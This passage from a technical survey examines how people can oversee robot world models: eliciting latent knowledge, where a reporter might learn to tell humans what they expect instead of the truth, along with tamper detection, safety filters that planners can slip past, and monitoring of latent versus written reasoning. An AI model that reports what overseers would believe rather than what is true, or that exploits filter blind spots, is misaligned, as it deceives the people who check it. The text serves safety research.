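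An obvious solution is to train a reporter, an additional output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the answers for simple cases in which they are sure what happened. Let $z$ be the internal state, $x$ the earlier footage and the actions, and $v$ the predicted video. Two quite different reporters could fit these answers:

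$$\text{direct translator: } T(z), \qquad \text{human simulator: } H(x, v).$$

The direct translator converts the model's state into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

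| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Thief visibly takes the diamond | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, obvious tampering | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, undetectable tampering | No | Gone | Safe |

Neither reporter makes errors in training, so more examples of the first three kinds can't distinguish them. People can't correctly label the fourth kind, because by definition they can't recognise it. If they sometimes label it "safe" by mistake, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

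This argument shows that training could produce the wrong reporter, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues grant that direct translation might be the most natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any proposal that has one plausible counterexample.

ELK also assumes that the state contains the missing fact. The colour-only wax model's state may have held almost no information about temperature for a reporter to find. But the state may sometimes contain more than the video shows. As described earlier, Esmati and colleagues could read physical plausibility from generators whose videos often break physical laws.

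### Attempts to get an honest report

One proposal is to give people AI assistants to help them label harder cases. But the reporter could then learn to simulate a person with an assistant, and would still fail when the tampering fools both. Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. But a reporter that translates has to handle the predictor's whole representation of the world, so simulating a person may become simpler as predictors grow more complex.

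The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. However, a reporter might also earn this reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant hidden difference, such as the position of a robot arm outside the camera's view.

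Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach that doesn't need a reporter to translate the predictor's state into words. Normally the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If it forecasts the same image because someone will tamper with the camera, its internal computation should differ, and a monitor could flag the difference. The monitor needs a good description of the normal computation, which nobody has for a large video model. It could also raise a false alarm when the diamond is safe for an unfamiliar reason.

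Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues studied this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred, and in some examples the measurements are positive only because of tampering. A detection method had to use a language model that could predict the measurements to separate real successes from faked ones. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance. A video version would be harder to build because it would need recordings in which the camera shows one thing but the experimenters know that another is true.

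### Putting predicted futures into words

A reporter of this kind already exists, at least for simple robot tasks. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, which describes a world model's predictions in words and uses the descriptions to choose a robot arm's actions. The arm had to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of chips, or put a fork in a bowl. Each task can be done in several ways. For example, the arm can grip the cup by its handle or with a finger inside the rim.

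FOREWARN works as follows:

1. The robot's controller proposes 100 plans, and the system groups them into six.
2. A DreamerV3 world model predicts 64 future latent states for each of the six.
3. A linear layer converts a quarter of these states into inputs for Llama 3.2, a model that handles images and text, which describes the outcome in a sentence.
4. The same Llama model reads the six descriptions and the user's instruction, and picks a plan.

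The researchers trained the third step by writing descriptions of what happened in real recordings and fine-tuning Llama to produce them from the predicted states. They then checked by hand whether the fine-tuned model described new recordings correctly, and compared it with other approaches on the cup and bag tasks.

| Describing model | What it receives | Correct descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
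| Fine-tuned Llama (FOREWARN) | Predicted latent states | 82 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Latent states computed from the real future | 85 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Current images and the planned actions as text | 37 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | Frames decoded from the prediction | 35 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | Real frames of the future | 52 |

Only Llama was trained for the task, so the gap between 82% and 35% doesn't show that latent states are easier to interpret than pictures. The two GPT-4o results are easier to compare, and its score fell 17 percentage points when decoded predictions replaced real frames. Llama's score fell only three points when predicted latent states replaced real ones. Much of GPT-4o's drop may therefore come from decoding rather than prediction, though two such different models may also respond differently to the same errors.

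The descriptions were useful for choosing plans. In 20 trials per task, the controller alone succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, while FOREWARN succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. A classifier trained to predict success directly from the latent states did equally well. But when the researchers changed the instructions, for example by saying that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the classifier's success rate fell to between 0% and 20%, while FOREWARN's stayed between 60% and 80%.

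None of this establishes that a description reports what is in the latent state. The researchers scored each description against what really happened, not what the world model had predicted. If the model wrongly predicts a grip on the bag's edge, a narrator trained on how such attempts usually end could still output "middle" and be marked correct. The fine-tuned Llama that received only current images and actions is a partial control for such guessing, and its 37% score suggests that the latent states contribute a lot. But it had to interpret long lists of numbers written as text, so its low score may be partly due to the format.

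The errors are also hard to trace. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the system's failures to inaccurate predictions by the world model. In the description test, however, 15% of the descriptions were wrong even when the latent states came from the real future, so those errors must come from the encoder, the narrator or the way the researchers judged the answers. Someone who reads a wrong description can't tell whether the world model made a bad prediction or the narrator misdescribed a good one.

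FOREWARN's narrator was trained on descriptions by people who had seen the recordings, just as the reporter in the vault is trained on people's answers. This is a sensible way to train it when nothing in the task is hidden from the camera. But if the arm blocked the camera's view of a crushed bag, the annotator would probably describe what they assumed had happened, and the narrator would be trained to repeat that assumption.

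One could test the narrator by keeping the current scene fixed and replacing the predicted states with those from a different plan. If the narrator reports the predicted states, it should then describe the other plan's outcome. A stricter test would use cases where the world model's forecast is known to be wrong. If the narrator describes the actual outcome in those cases, it reflects the world more accurately than it reflects the model's forecast, so it is useful for choosing plans but less useful for finding the model's errors.

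## What goes wrong when a planner relies on dynamics that nobody can inspect?

FOREWARN compared six plans and described each of them in words. Most planners that use a latent world model compare hundreds or thousands of candidates and give each one a single score without describing it. The robot carries out the plan with the best score, and nobody sees the predicted futures the scores were based on.

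### One planning cycle in latent space

V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input, has a planner simple enough to follow in full. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a person gives a robot arm a photograph of the goal, for example a cup held in the gripper. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal state $z_g$ and the current camera frame into a state $z_k$. Each is a 16 by 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, or 360,448 numbers in all.
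2. The planner draws 800 candidate action sequences $a_{1:T}$ at random. An action is seven numbers that specify how far to move and turn the gripper and how far to open or close it.
3. The predictor $P$ rolls each sequence forward from $z_k$ and the gripper's measured position $s_k$. The planner scores the result by its distance from the goal:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \| P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \|_1.$$

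4. The planner shifts its random draws towards the best-scoring sequences and repeats steps 2 and 3. After ten rounds, it takes the average of the distribution it has reached.
5. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method. In one comparison, each sequence was a single action long, so the planner evaluated 8,000 actions before every move. This took 16 seconds on one graphics card. Planning with Cosmos, a video diffusion model, took four minutes per move with a tenth as many actions.

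The score adds up differences over the whole grid. A misplaced cup raises it, but so does a moved shadow. A small glass lying on its side may hardly affect the score because the glass covers only a few patches. In longer plans, the score uses only the last predicted state, so a plan that bumps into something on the way isn't penalized if the final state still matches the photograph.

The researchers ran each task ten times in each of two laboratories that do not appear in the training recordings. The comparison model, Octo, imitates recorded robot actions instead of planning.

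| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) | Octo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

For the last two tasks, people also gave the planner photographs of two intermediate stages, so it never had to work out that it must grasp an object before moving it.

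Even successful moves relied on inaccurate predictions. In one reaching task, the correct move was 10 centimetres, but a move of about 5 scored best. Replanning after every action makes up for this kind of error, and the gripper still ended within 4 centimetres of its goal. Errors in direction are more troublesome. The model has to infer from the picture which way the arm's axes point, often without the base of the arm in view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

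*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) removes the intermediate photographs and gives the planner only a picture of the final state. It trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The scenes and encoders differ from those in the earlier tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the low pick-and-place score suggests that the intermediate photographs had supplied much of the plan in those tests.

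It is often unclear which component causes a planner's failures. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) offers some evidence from four families of arm tasks. With V-JEPA 2.1, the planner succeeded 35.2% of the time. A different predictor raised the success rate to 58.3% with the same patch representation and distance score, so the original transition model was responsible for a good share of the failures. Switching to a representation organised by objects raised the rate further, to 86.1%.

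### How small errors grow

In a rollout, later predictions build on earlier mistakes. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and magnifies any existing error by at most a factor $L$. The error $e_k$ after $k$ steps then obeys

$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1).$$

With $L = 1$ the limit is simply $k\varepsilon$. For a one-step error of 0.01, this gives:

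| Growth factor $L$ | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

All three models perform equally well in a one-step test. After 50 steps, the third model's error could be more than a hundred times the first's. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. But true states lie between 0 and 1, so an error limit of 11.6 for the third model is too loose to guarantee anything about its predictions.

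An engineer with a physics engine can often tell where errors will grow. A ball rolling freely keeps its speed, so a slight error in speed leads to a steadily growing error in position. A collision can turn a slight error in direction into a large one. With a latent model, she can only nudge some states and measure how the nudges grow, which leaves out every state she didn't try. A latent error of 0.16 has no fixed physical meaning, since it could be an error in the lighting or in the position of a knife.

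One remedy is to include rollouts in training. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained with two-step rollouts. Zholus and colleagues first did the same, and tested their models on a simulated task in which an arm has to reach around a kitchen appliance. Larger models were not reliably better, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the researchers lengthened the rollouts to ten steps in the last phase of training, prediction error fell, and success on the task now rose clearly with training compute. They attribute the gain to less accumulation of error, but they also added higher-resolution video in that phase, so the longer rollouts may not explain all of it.

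Zholus and colleagues propose average rollout error as an easier alternative to testing on robots, because it tracked planning success closely across their models. It is a good way to choose which model to train, but it doesn't show which plans will fail. It can also hide a missing ability. Average error fell smoothly as training computation increased, but no model could push an object towards a target until training used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

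The other remedy is replanning, which uses each new frame to replace the predicted state with a fresh estimate. It can correct only what the camera shows, and only after the robot has acted, so the correction may come after the robot has already spilled the rice.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

A planner also picks out errors. Write the predicted value of plan $i$ as its true value plus an error,

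$$\hat{J}_i = J_i + \eta_i,$$

and suppose that all plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The average prediction is then correct, but the highest one is too high. The best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average, the best-looking of 100 by 2.5 and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2.

If the plans really are equally good, the only harm is that the chosen plan's predicted value is too high. But the planner can choose a worse plan when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 10 and the model rates it correctly. The alternatives are unfamiliar plans, each worth 8, which the model rates with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If any alternative is rated above 10, the planner will choose a worse plan. Extending the search from 10 alternatives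 to 100 raises the chance of this from about 21% to about 90%.

In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues give an example of a failure that can happen without an attacker. A robot's internal state has lost track of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path because it looks good, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves the robot too little time to stop.

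In practice, candidate plans are seldom independent. Similar plans tend to share their errors, which leaves less random variation for the planner to select from. The cross-entropy method counteracts this reduction, because each round draws more candidates near those that scored best in the previous one. If those scored well because of a prediction error, the search moves further into the region where the error occurs. Wang and colleagues note a related problem, that a policy learned from imagined rollouts can keep the model's biases even after the model is no longer in use.

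MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, can plan well with a model that is unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains that MuZero learns to predict only future reward, value (the total reward still to come) and the actions its own search would favour. It uses these predictions to search a tree of possible moves. It has no training target for what the scene will look like.

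In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He (2023) found that MuZero's learned model struggles to evaluate policies that did not appear in training. This limits how much planning can improve the agent's existing policy. MuZero's policy network reduces this problem by steering the search towards promising moves, for which the model is more accurate.

MuZero's success in play is therefore weak evidence that its model could be used to answer other questions. In chess, an agent that never gives up its queen plays no games that would expose a wrong prediction about queen sacrifices. Similarly, a robot's model may be least accurate when a safety reviewer uses it to predict what would happen if the robot behaved unusually.

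Other planners restrict their search more crudely. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. Zholus and colleagues drew candidate actions from a uniform distribution, and they list the lack of a learned policy to propose actions as a limitation.

### Choosing among imagined videos

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot policy to propose plans and a world model to evaluate them. The policy, $\pi_0$, takes camera images and a written instruction as input. DreamSteer samples five short action sequences from it and adds eight fixed ones, six that move the gripper in a straight line and two that open or close it. A latent world model predicts ten steps for each of the 13 candidates, and a decoder turns the predictions into images. A separate value model estimates how much progress the robot makes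 towards completing the instruction from each image to the next. DreamSteer adds up these estimates, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest total.

On pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, success rose from 23.75% with the policy alone to 66.25%, over 80 trials. In scenes with several objects, the robot followed the instruction correctly in 56.25% of trials, up from 38.75%. Choosing at random from the same 13 candidates failed, so the ranking contributed. The eight fixed movements never succeeded by themselves.

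This is good evidence that latent predictions can improve a robot's choices without being very accurate. Cui and colleagues compared the value model's scores for real clips with its scores for imagined versions of the same clips and found a correlation of 0.66, so the imagined scores account for about 44% of the variation in the real ones. The correlation may overstate how well the system ranks plans, because it covers a range of recorded clips, some of which may be easy to tell apart, whereas the robot has to choose among 13 futures that all start from the same scene.

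People can also check DreamSteer's decoded images. But another neural network chooses among the futures, and the images have all the weaknesses of decoders described in the previous section. The selection rule has no minimum score, so if all 13 futures are bad, the robot carries out the highest-scoring one anyway. A steering decision takes about 13 seconds, which would give a person time to reject the chosen future but hardly enough to compare all the candidates.

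### Hazards that the state doesn't contain

Even a perfect search can't avoid a hazard that is missing from the latent state. Kim and colleagues distinguish two versions of this problem, illustrated by their experiments in the previous section. In an estimation gap, as with the hot wax, the observations don't reveal whether the situation is already unsafe. In a prediction gap, as with the rice and the opaque bottle, the failure is obvious once it happens, but earlier observations aren't enough to predict it reliably.

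To detect estimation gaps, they measured how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label.

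| Observation | Wax | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.221 | 0.962 |
| Infrared image (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 0.221 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.968 |

Kim and colleagues estimated these ratios with linear probes, which give a lower limit. The low ratio for colour images of wax could therefore also mean that the information is present in a form that a linear probe can't read, but the failure of the colour-only safety controller makes this less likely.

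In the rice task, the colour image scores 0.962 because it shows spills that have already happened. To test for a gap in prediction instead, Kim and colleagues ran each model 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted safety of the outcome with the real one. The colour-only model and the model with touch had nearly the same F1, a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, at 0.988 and 0.991. But on the sequences where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three quarters of the time, so an average over mostly easy cases can hide differences in the cases that matter for safety.

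They propose a remedy for each gap. For the wax, the remedy is the extra training on infrared images described in the previous section, and their measurements help explain why it worked. The current colour image still revealed little about whether the wax was too hot (a ratio of 0.15), but the F1 score for predicted outcomes rose from 0.899 to 0.943.

For the rice, the researchers made the robot more cautious without changing the model. They recorded 50 spills and the spill probability the model had predicted for each, then set a threshold that only about 12% of these predictions would fall below. The robot could pour only when the predicted probability was below the threshold, which was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model.

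The threshold kept spills close to the target rate, and over 50 trials with a full bottle, both robots poured and spilled rice 14% of the time. But the threshold also prevented many harmless pours. With an empty bottle, the robot with touch poured 60% of the time and the colour-only robot only 18%. The method also assumes that future spills resemble the recorded ones, so a different bottle might need new recordings.

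Missing information about force causes similar failures. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compares a planner whose representation was trained partly with touch data to one that uses V-JEPA 2.1. The first succeeded at grasping and lifting an object in 43 of 50 scenes, and the second in 27 of the same 50. In one scene, the V-JEPA 2.1 planner lifted the object only 8.2 centimetres and squeezed it with up to 8.9 newtons, when the task required at least 10 centimetres and at most 8 newtons. A goal photograph can show the right height but ordinarily not how hard the gripper may squeeze.

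### Safety filters and their blind spots

The wax controller was a latent safety filter, which overrides the robot's usual controller when it predicts danger. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied an established method from control theory to learned latent states. The paper compared the filter with one that was given the car's true position, in a task where the car had to avoid an obstacle.

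The filter starts with a classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled examples to be positive for safe states and negative for failures. This isn't enough, because a car can be certain to crash before it touches anything. The filter therefore needs a value $V$ that takes the future into account:

$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z_t),\ \max_{a} V(z_{t+1}) \Big\}.$$

The value $V$ of a state is the lowest safety score the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose a car's present score is 3. Driving straight on leads to a state with value −1, and turning leads to one with value 2. Turning is safer, so the car's value is the smaller of 3 and 2, which is 2. If the car is already too close to turn, every action leads to a negative value, and $V$ is negative even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The filter checks the value of the state that the next proposed action should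 lead to, and substitutes its own safest action if that value is too low.

If the encoder gives a full bottle and an empty bottle the same state $z$, then $\ell(z)$ and $V(z)$ are the same for both, however good the classifier and its labels are. The filter can also detect danger but respond badly. Kim and colleagues' colour-only wax filter tended to take over early, but the fallback action it had learned usually left the pan on the hotplate.

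Second, the formula searches for the action with the safest predicted outcome, so it can pick an unsafe action because the model wrongly predicts that it leads to safety. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example. A simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the training data never showed it entering one of them. In the model's rollouts of the car driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place outside. A filter trained on such rollouts would learn that driving into the region is a way to escape.

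A filter is less reliable when the planner searches for plans it will accept. If a filter mistakenly passes 1% of dangerous plans, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 dangerous plans gets through is 63%. The planner can find such a plan without any intention to deceive the filter, just by favouring plans that look useful and pass.

### Can a filter detect that its model is wrong?

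Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. Their system, UNISafe, checks the step that led to a predicted state by training several networks on the same data to predict the next state and measuring how much they disagree. Checking only whether the predicted state looks unusual isn't enough, because the imagined car landed in an ordinary place.

The measure separates ignorance from ordinary randomness. If two networks both predict that a ball will stop somewhere between 1 and 5 metres away, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. If one confidently predicts 1 metre and the other 5, they disagree, probably because the training data didn't settle the matter. UNISafe responds only to the second kind of uncertainty. Writing $u$ for the disagreement, it replaces the safety score with

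$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new score is negative whenever $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, so the filter avoids unfamiliar steps just as it avoids known failures. Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that a chosen share of familiar steps stays below it. In simulation and on a real arm, including a game of Jenga in which few of the ways the tower could fall appeared in training, they report that the filter prevented failures its model had not learned to predict.

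Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car went 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low everywhere, including in the zone, and filters based on earlier methods failed to prevent the car from crashing. The car's position and steering were familiar from training and only their consequences had changed, so the networks' predictions still agreed.

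Cao and Bansal therefore compare each prediction with what happens next. Their filter measures the distance between the predicted state $\hat{z}_t$ and the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers once the new frame arrives. From recent errors it calculates a radius $q$, and it then uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\|_2 \le q} V(z).$$

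When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter rarely intervenes. When the car entered the slippery zone, prediction errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. The guarantee covers errors in latent space and doesn't directly limit the number of crashes. The proof assumes the new drive is statistically like the drives used to set the largest allowed radius. If those drives included no slippery floor, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the slippery floor tested in the experiment, although the filter handled it.

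The method needs at least one surprising observation before it can react, which may be too late at the edge of a staircase. It also depends on the encoder. If hot and cooler wax look the same, the predicted and inferred states can agree perfectly while the pan overheats. Ensemble disagreement and observed error can reveal that a model is wrong about what its sensors measure, but neither can recover information the sensors don't capture.

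### What written reasoning leaves behind

A language model can solve a problem by writing out a chain of thought, which a person or another program can check for mistakes or bad intentions. For example, to work out how many days it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day, a model might write that 3 × 400 is 1,200 and that 1,200 ÷ 20 is 60. V-JEPA 2-AC instead represents each predicted moment as a grid of 360,448 unlabelled numbers.

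A written chain of thought can omit what determined the answer, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. Some language models also reason in latent states instead of words, which saves computation but leaves no text to read. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much harder this makes monitoring. They put a hint in the question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and ran each model with and without it. If the answer changed to match the hint, the model had relied on it. A monitor then had to detect this reliance using only the run with the hint.

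The most consistent monitor for both written and latent reasoning was a probe on the model's activations as it gave its answer. Written reasoning helped most in mathematics, where the steps might lead to one number while the final answer repeated the hint. It helped less with everyday questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Translating the latent states back into text made up for the missing written reasoning in mathematics but not on everyday questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

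This is mildly encouraging for latent planners, since it suggests that some monitoring is still possible without the text. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints. The probe also learned from labelled examples of the exact behaviour it was meant to find. Monitoring was less accurate on unfamiliar everyday questions.

Labels of this kind are harder to get for a robot's planner. One could remove an object from a simulated scene, plan again from the same starting point, and record whether the chosen action changes. A probe trained on many such pairs might detect when a plan depends on that object. But there would be no labels for hazards that nobody thought to vary. Research on eliciting latent knowledge faces the same problem with tampering that nobody can recognise.

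## Does building an explicit state into the model make it easier to oversee?

Researchers use probes to search a trained network for an object's position. Designers can avoid this search by reserving variables for the position before training. Some designs reserve only a few coordinates, while others replace the whole transition with equations. More structure should leave less for a person to work out, provided that the variables represent what their names suggest.

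### Naming a few coordinates

The lightest change is to add training targets without changing the network. PSG-JEPA, the model in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, is trained to match each latent state to the robot's measured state, and pairs of latent states to the change in its joint angles between them. The targets are used only in training, so the model takes no more compute to run. It beat other latent world models at planning, and at policy learning in simulation and on a real robot.

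The benefit is smaller for someone supervising the robot. The robot's sensors already report its current joint angles, so the extra training can help mainly by making the predicted angles readable. The training does not label the cup or the knife on the table.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which an encoder's representations stay varied but omit physical variables that planning needs. Adding supervision on physical quantities improved planning, particularly when training data were scarce. The output layer that estimates these quantities can also help a planner satisfy explicit physical constraints.

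Automatically generated labels may not be enough. *EVEWorld* (2026) tested labels for boxes, contacts and paths that software inferred from the written instruction and from colour and motion in the video. The "model laziness rate", where lower is better, fell by 7%, but the confidence interval ran from a 52% fall to a 69% rise, so the test can't show whether the labels helped.

### A scene made of particles

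Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Particle World Models*, make the state itself out of separate pieces of the scene, called particles. Their model works in four stages:

1. The encoder divides a frame into patches and proposes one point of interest in each. It gives every point six named numbers, two for position, two for size, and one each for depth and transparency. A few unnamed numbers describe the point's appearance, and a separate particle describes the background.
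2. A second network infers a separate latent action, of seven numbers, for each particle. In a rollout, where the next state is unknown, it samples the latent actions from the states so far.
3. A transformer predicts the next set of particles from the earlier ones and their latent actions.
4. The decoder draws each particle as a small picture, places it at the right position and size, and uses depth to decide which pictures go in front.

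The model learns by reconstructing video, without object labels. A penalty on the squared transparency values, where 1 means fully visible, leaves only some particles active. These have to cover the scene between them, which pushes them away from the patch centres and onto objects. For one set of robot videos, the state had 644 numbers, with ten for each of 64 particles and four for the background. V-JEPA 2-AC uses over 500 times as many numbers per frame, though for more varied video.

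Daniel and colleagues compared the model with one that has the same transformer and about the same number of parameters, but uses fixed patches instead of particles. They measured Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and where a lower score is better.

| Videos | Text instruction? | Fixed patches | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchy (robot arm) | No | 140.1 | 85.5 |
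| BAIR (robot arm) | No | 164.4 | 163.9 |
| Super Mario Bros | No | 277.4 | 196.0 |
| LanguageTable (robot arm) | Yes | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| Bridge (robot arm) | Yes | 146.9 | 47.8 |

An explicit state needn't make predictions worse, but the particle model doesn't lead the field. On a standard low-resolution version of BAIR, it scored 89.4 (lower is better). Seven of the 14 earlier models listed for comparison did better, and the best scored 62. Daniel and colleagues describe their model as comparable to many larger ones, which is fair.

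These scores evaluate the videos, not whether the particles match real objects. A particle may cover only part of an object, and its "depth" is just the order in which the decoder stacks the pictures, which may not match distance from the camera.

Each particle also has to stay near the patch it came from, and when it reaches the edge of its region, its features pass to a neighbour. A ball that crosses the picture is therefore represented by a series of particles, so a monitor that followed one of them would lose the ball. Particles have no velocity attribute either, so the transformer has to infer velocity from earlier frames, in activations that are as hard to read as any other transformer's.

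### Building the law of motion into the transition

In Latent Dynamics Reasoning (LDR), most of the transition is arithmetic that a person can follow. The method, described in *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), starts with an encoder that turns each frame into a set of feature maps, which are grids that each show where some learned visual pattern is strong. For each map, the method keeps only the centre of the activity and how widely the activity spreads. These centres and spreads make up the state $s$.

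The model receives three frames. Subtracting neighbouring states gives two velocities, and subtracting the velocities gives an acceleration:

$$\dot s_0 = s_1 - s_0, \qquad \dot s_1 = s_2 - s_1, \qquad \ddot s_0 = \dot s_1 - \dot s_0.$$

From then on, a small network $f$ predicts only how the acceleration changes. Fixed addition does the rest:

$$\ddot s_{t-2} = \ddot s_{t-3} + f(\dot s_{t-3}, s_{t-3}), \qquad \dot s_{t-1} = \dot s_{t-2} + \ddot s_{t-2}, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} + \dot s_{t-1}.$$

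Suppose a falling ball is at positions 0, 1 and 4 in three successive frames, measured downwards. Its velocities are 1 and 3, and its acceleration is 2. If $f$ outputs zero, the next velocity is 5 and the next position is 9, as expected under constant gravity. The decoder then produces the next frame by warping the third one to fit the new state.

Li and colleagues tested LDR on five simulated tasks with one or two balls: steady motion, a thrown ball, a collision, a bouncing ball, and a ball that grows or shrinks as it moves. Training used speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.4. The harder tests went beyond both ends of these ranges, with speeds from 0.05 to 6 and radii from 0.6 to 2. They compared LDR, which has 4 million parameters, with a video diffusion transformer that has 106 million. The table gives the average error in the ball's position, inside and outside the training range.

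| Training | Frame size (pixels) | Diffusion, inside | Diffusion, outside | LDR, inside | LDR, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per task | 256 × 256 | 0.069 | 0.369 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| One model for all tasks | 256 × 256 | 0.086 | 0.592 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| One model per task | 128 × 128 | 0.126 | 0.313 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| One model for all tasks | 128 × 128 | 0.094 | 0.222 | 0.090 | 0.114 |

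At the higher resolution, the diffusion model's error rose more than 20 times as much as LDR's when both were tested outside the training range. In the last row, LDR's advantage was only about fivefold. Each result comes from a single training run.

Both parts of the design contributed. With separate models at the higher resolution, LDR's error rose by 0.013 outside the range. It rose by 0.168 when the network predicted the next state directly instead of using the fixed additions, and by 0.090 when Li and colleagues kept the additions but replaced the centres and spreads with ordinary dense features.

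Much of the physics in LDR's tests was never learned, although the LDR paper describes it as the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond its training distribution. In three of the five tasks (steady motion, a thrown ball, and a ball that changes size at a constant rate), the acceleration doesn't change, so if the state follows the ball accurately, $f$ only has to output zero. Collisions and bounces test the learned part. On these, the error of the higher-resolution, one-model-per-task version of LDR rose by 0.041 after a collision and 0.018 for bouncing balls, compared with 0.009 or less on the other three tasks. LDR still had a large advantage over the diffusion model, whose error rose by 0.263 and 0.179.

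LDR's variables are also less readable than the words "position" and "velocity" suggest. The centre of activity in a feature map isn't necessarily the centre of a ball. If one map responds equally to two balls, at positions 2 and 8, its centre is at 5, where there is no ball. If the balls roll towards each other at the same speed, the centre has a velocity of zero. The spread would shrink, but someone who looked only at the velocity variable would conclude that nothing was moving. Li and colleagues measured the balls' positions in the predicted frames, so their results don't show how well individual state variables match the balls.

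### Maps, simulators and programs

A driving model such as OccWorld predicts maps of occupied space, which a person can check for collisions without decoding anything. But *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* points out that the networks that predict these maps remain black boxes. Also, a single map shows where a pedestrian is but not whether she is about to step into the road.

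A physics simulator also makes the transition explicit. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, replay real interactions in a simulator, and adjust its physical and visual parameters until the simulation matches them. The simulator's equations then predict how a robot's action will change the positions, velocities and contacts of named objects.

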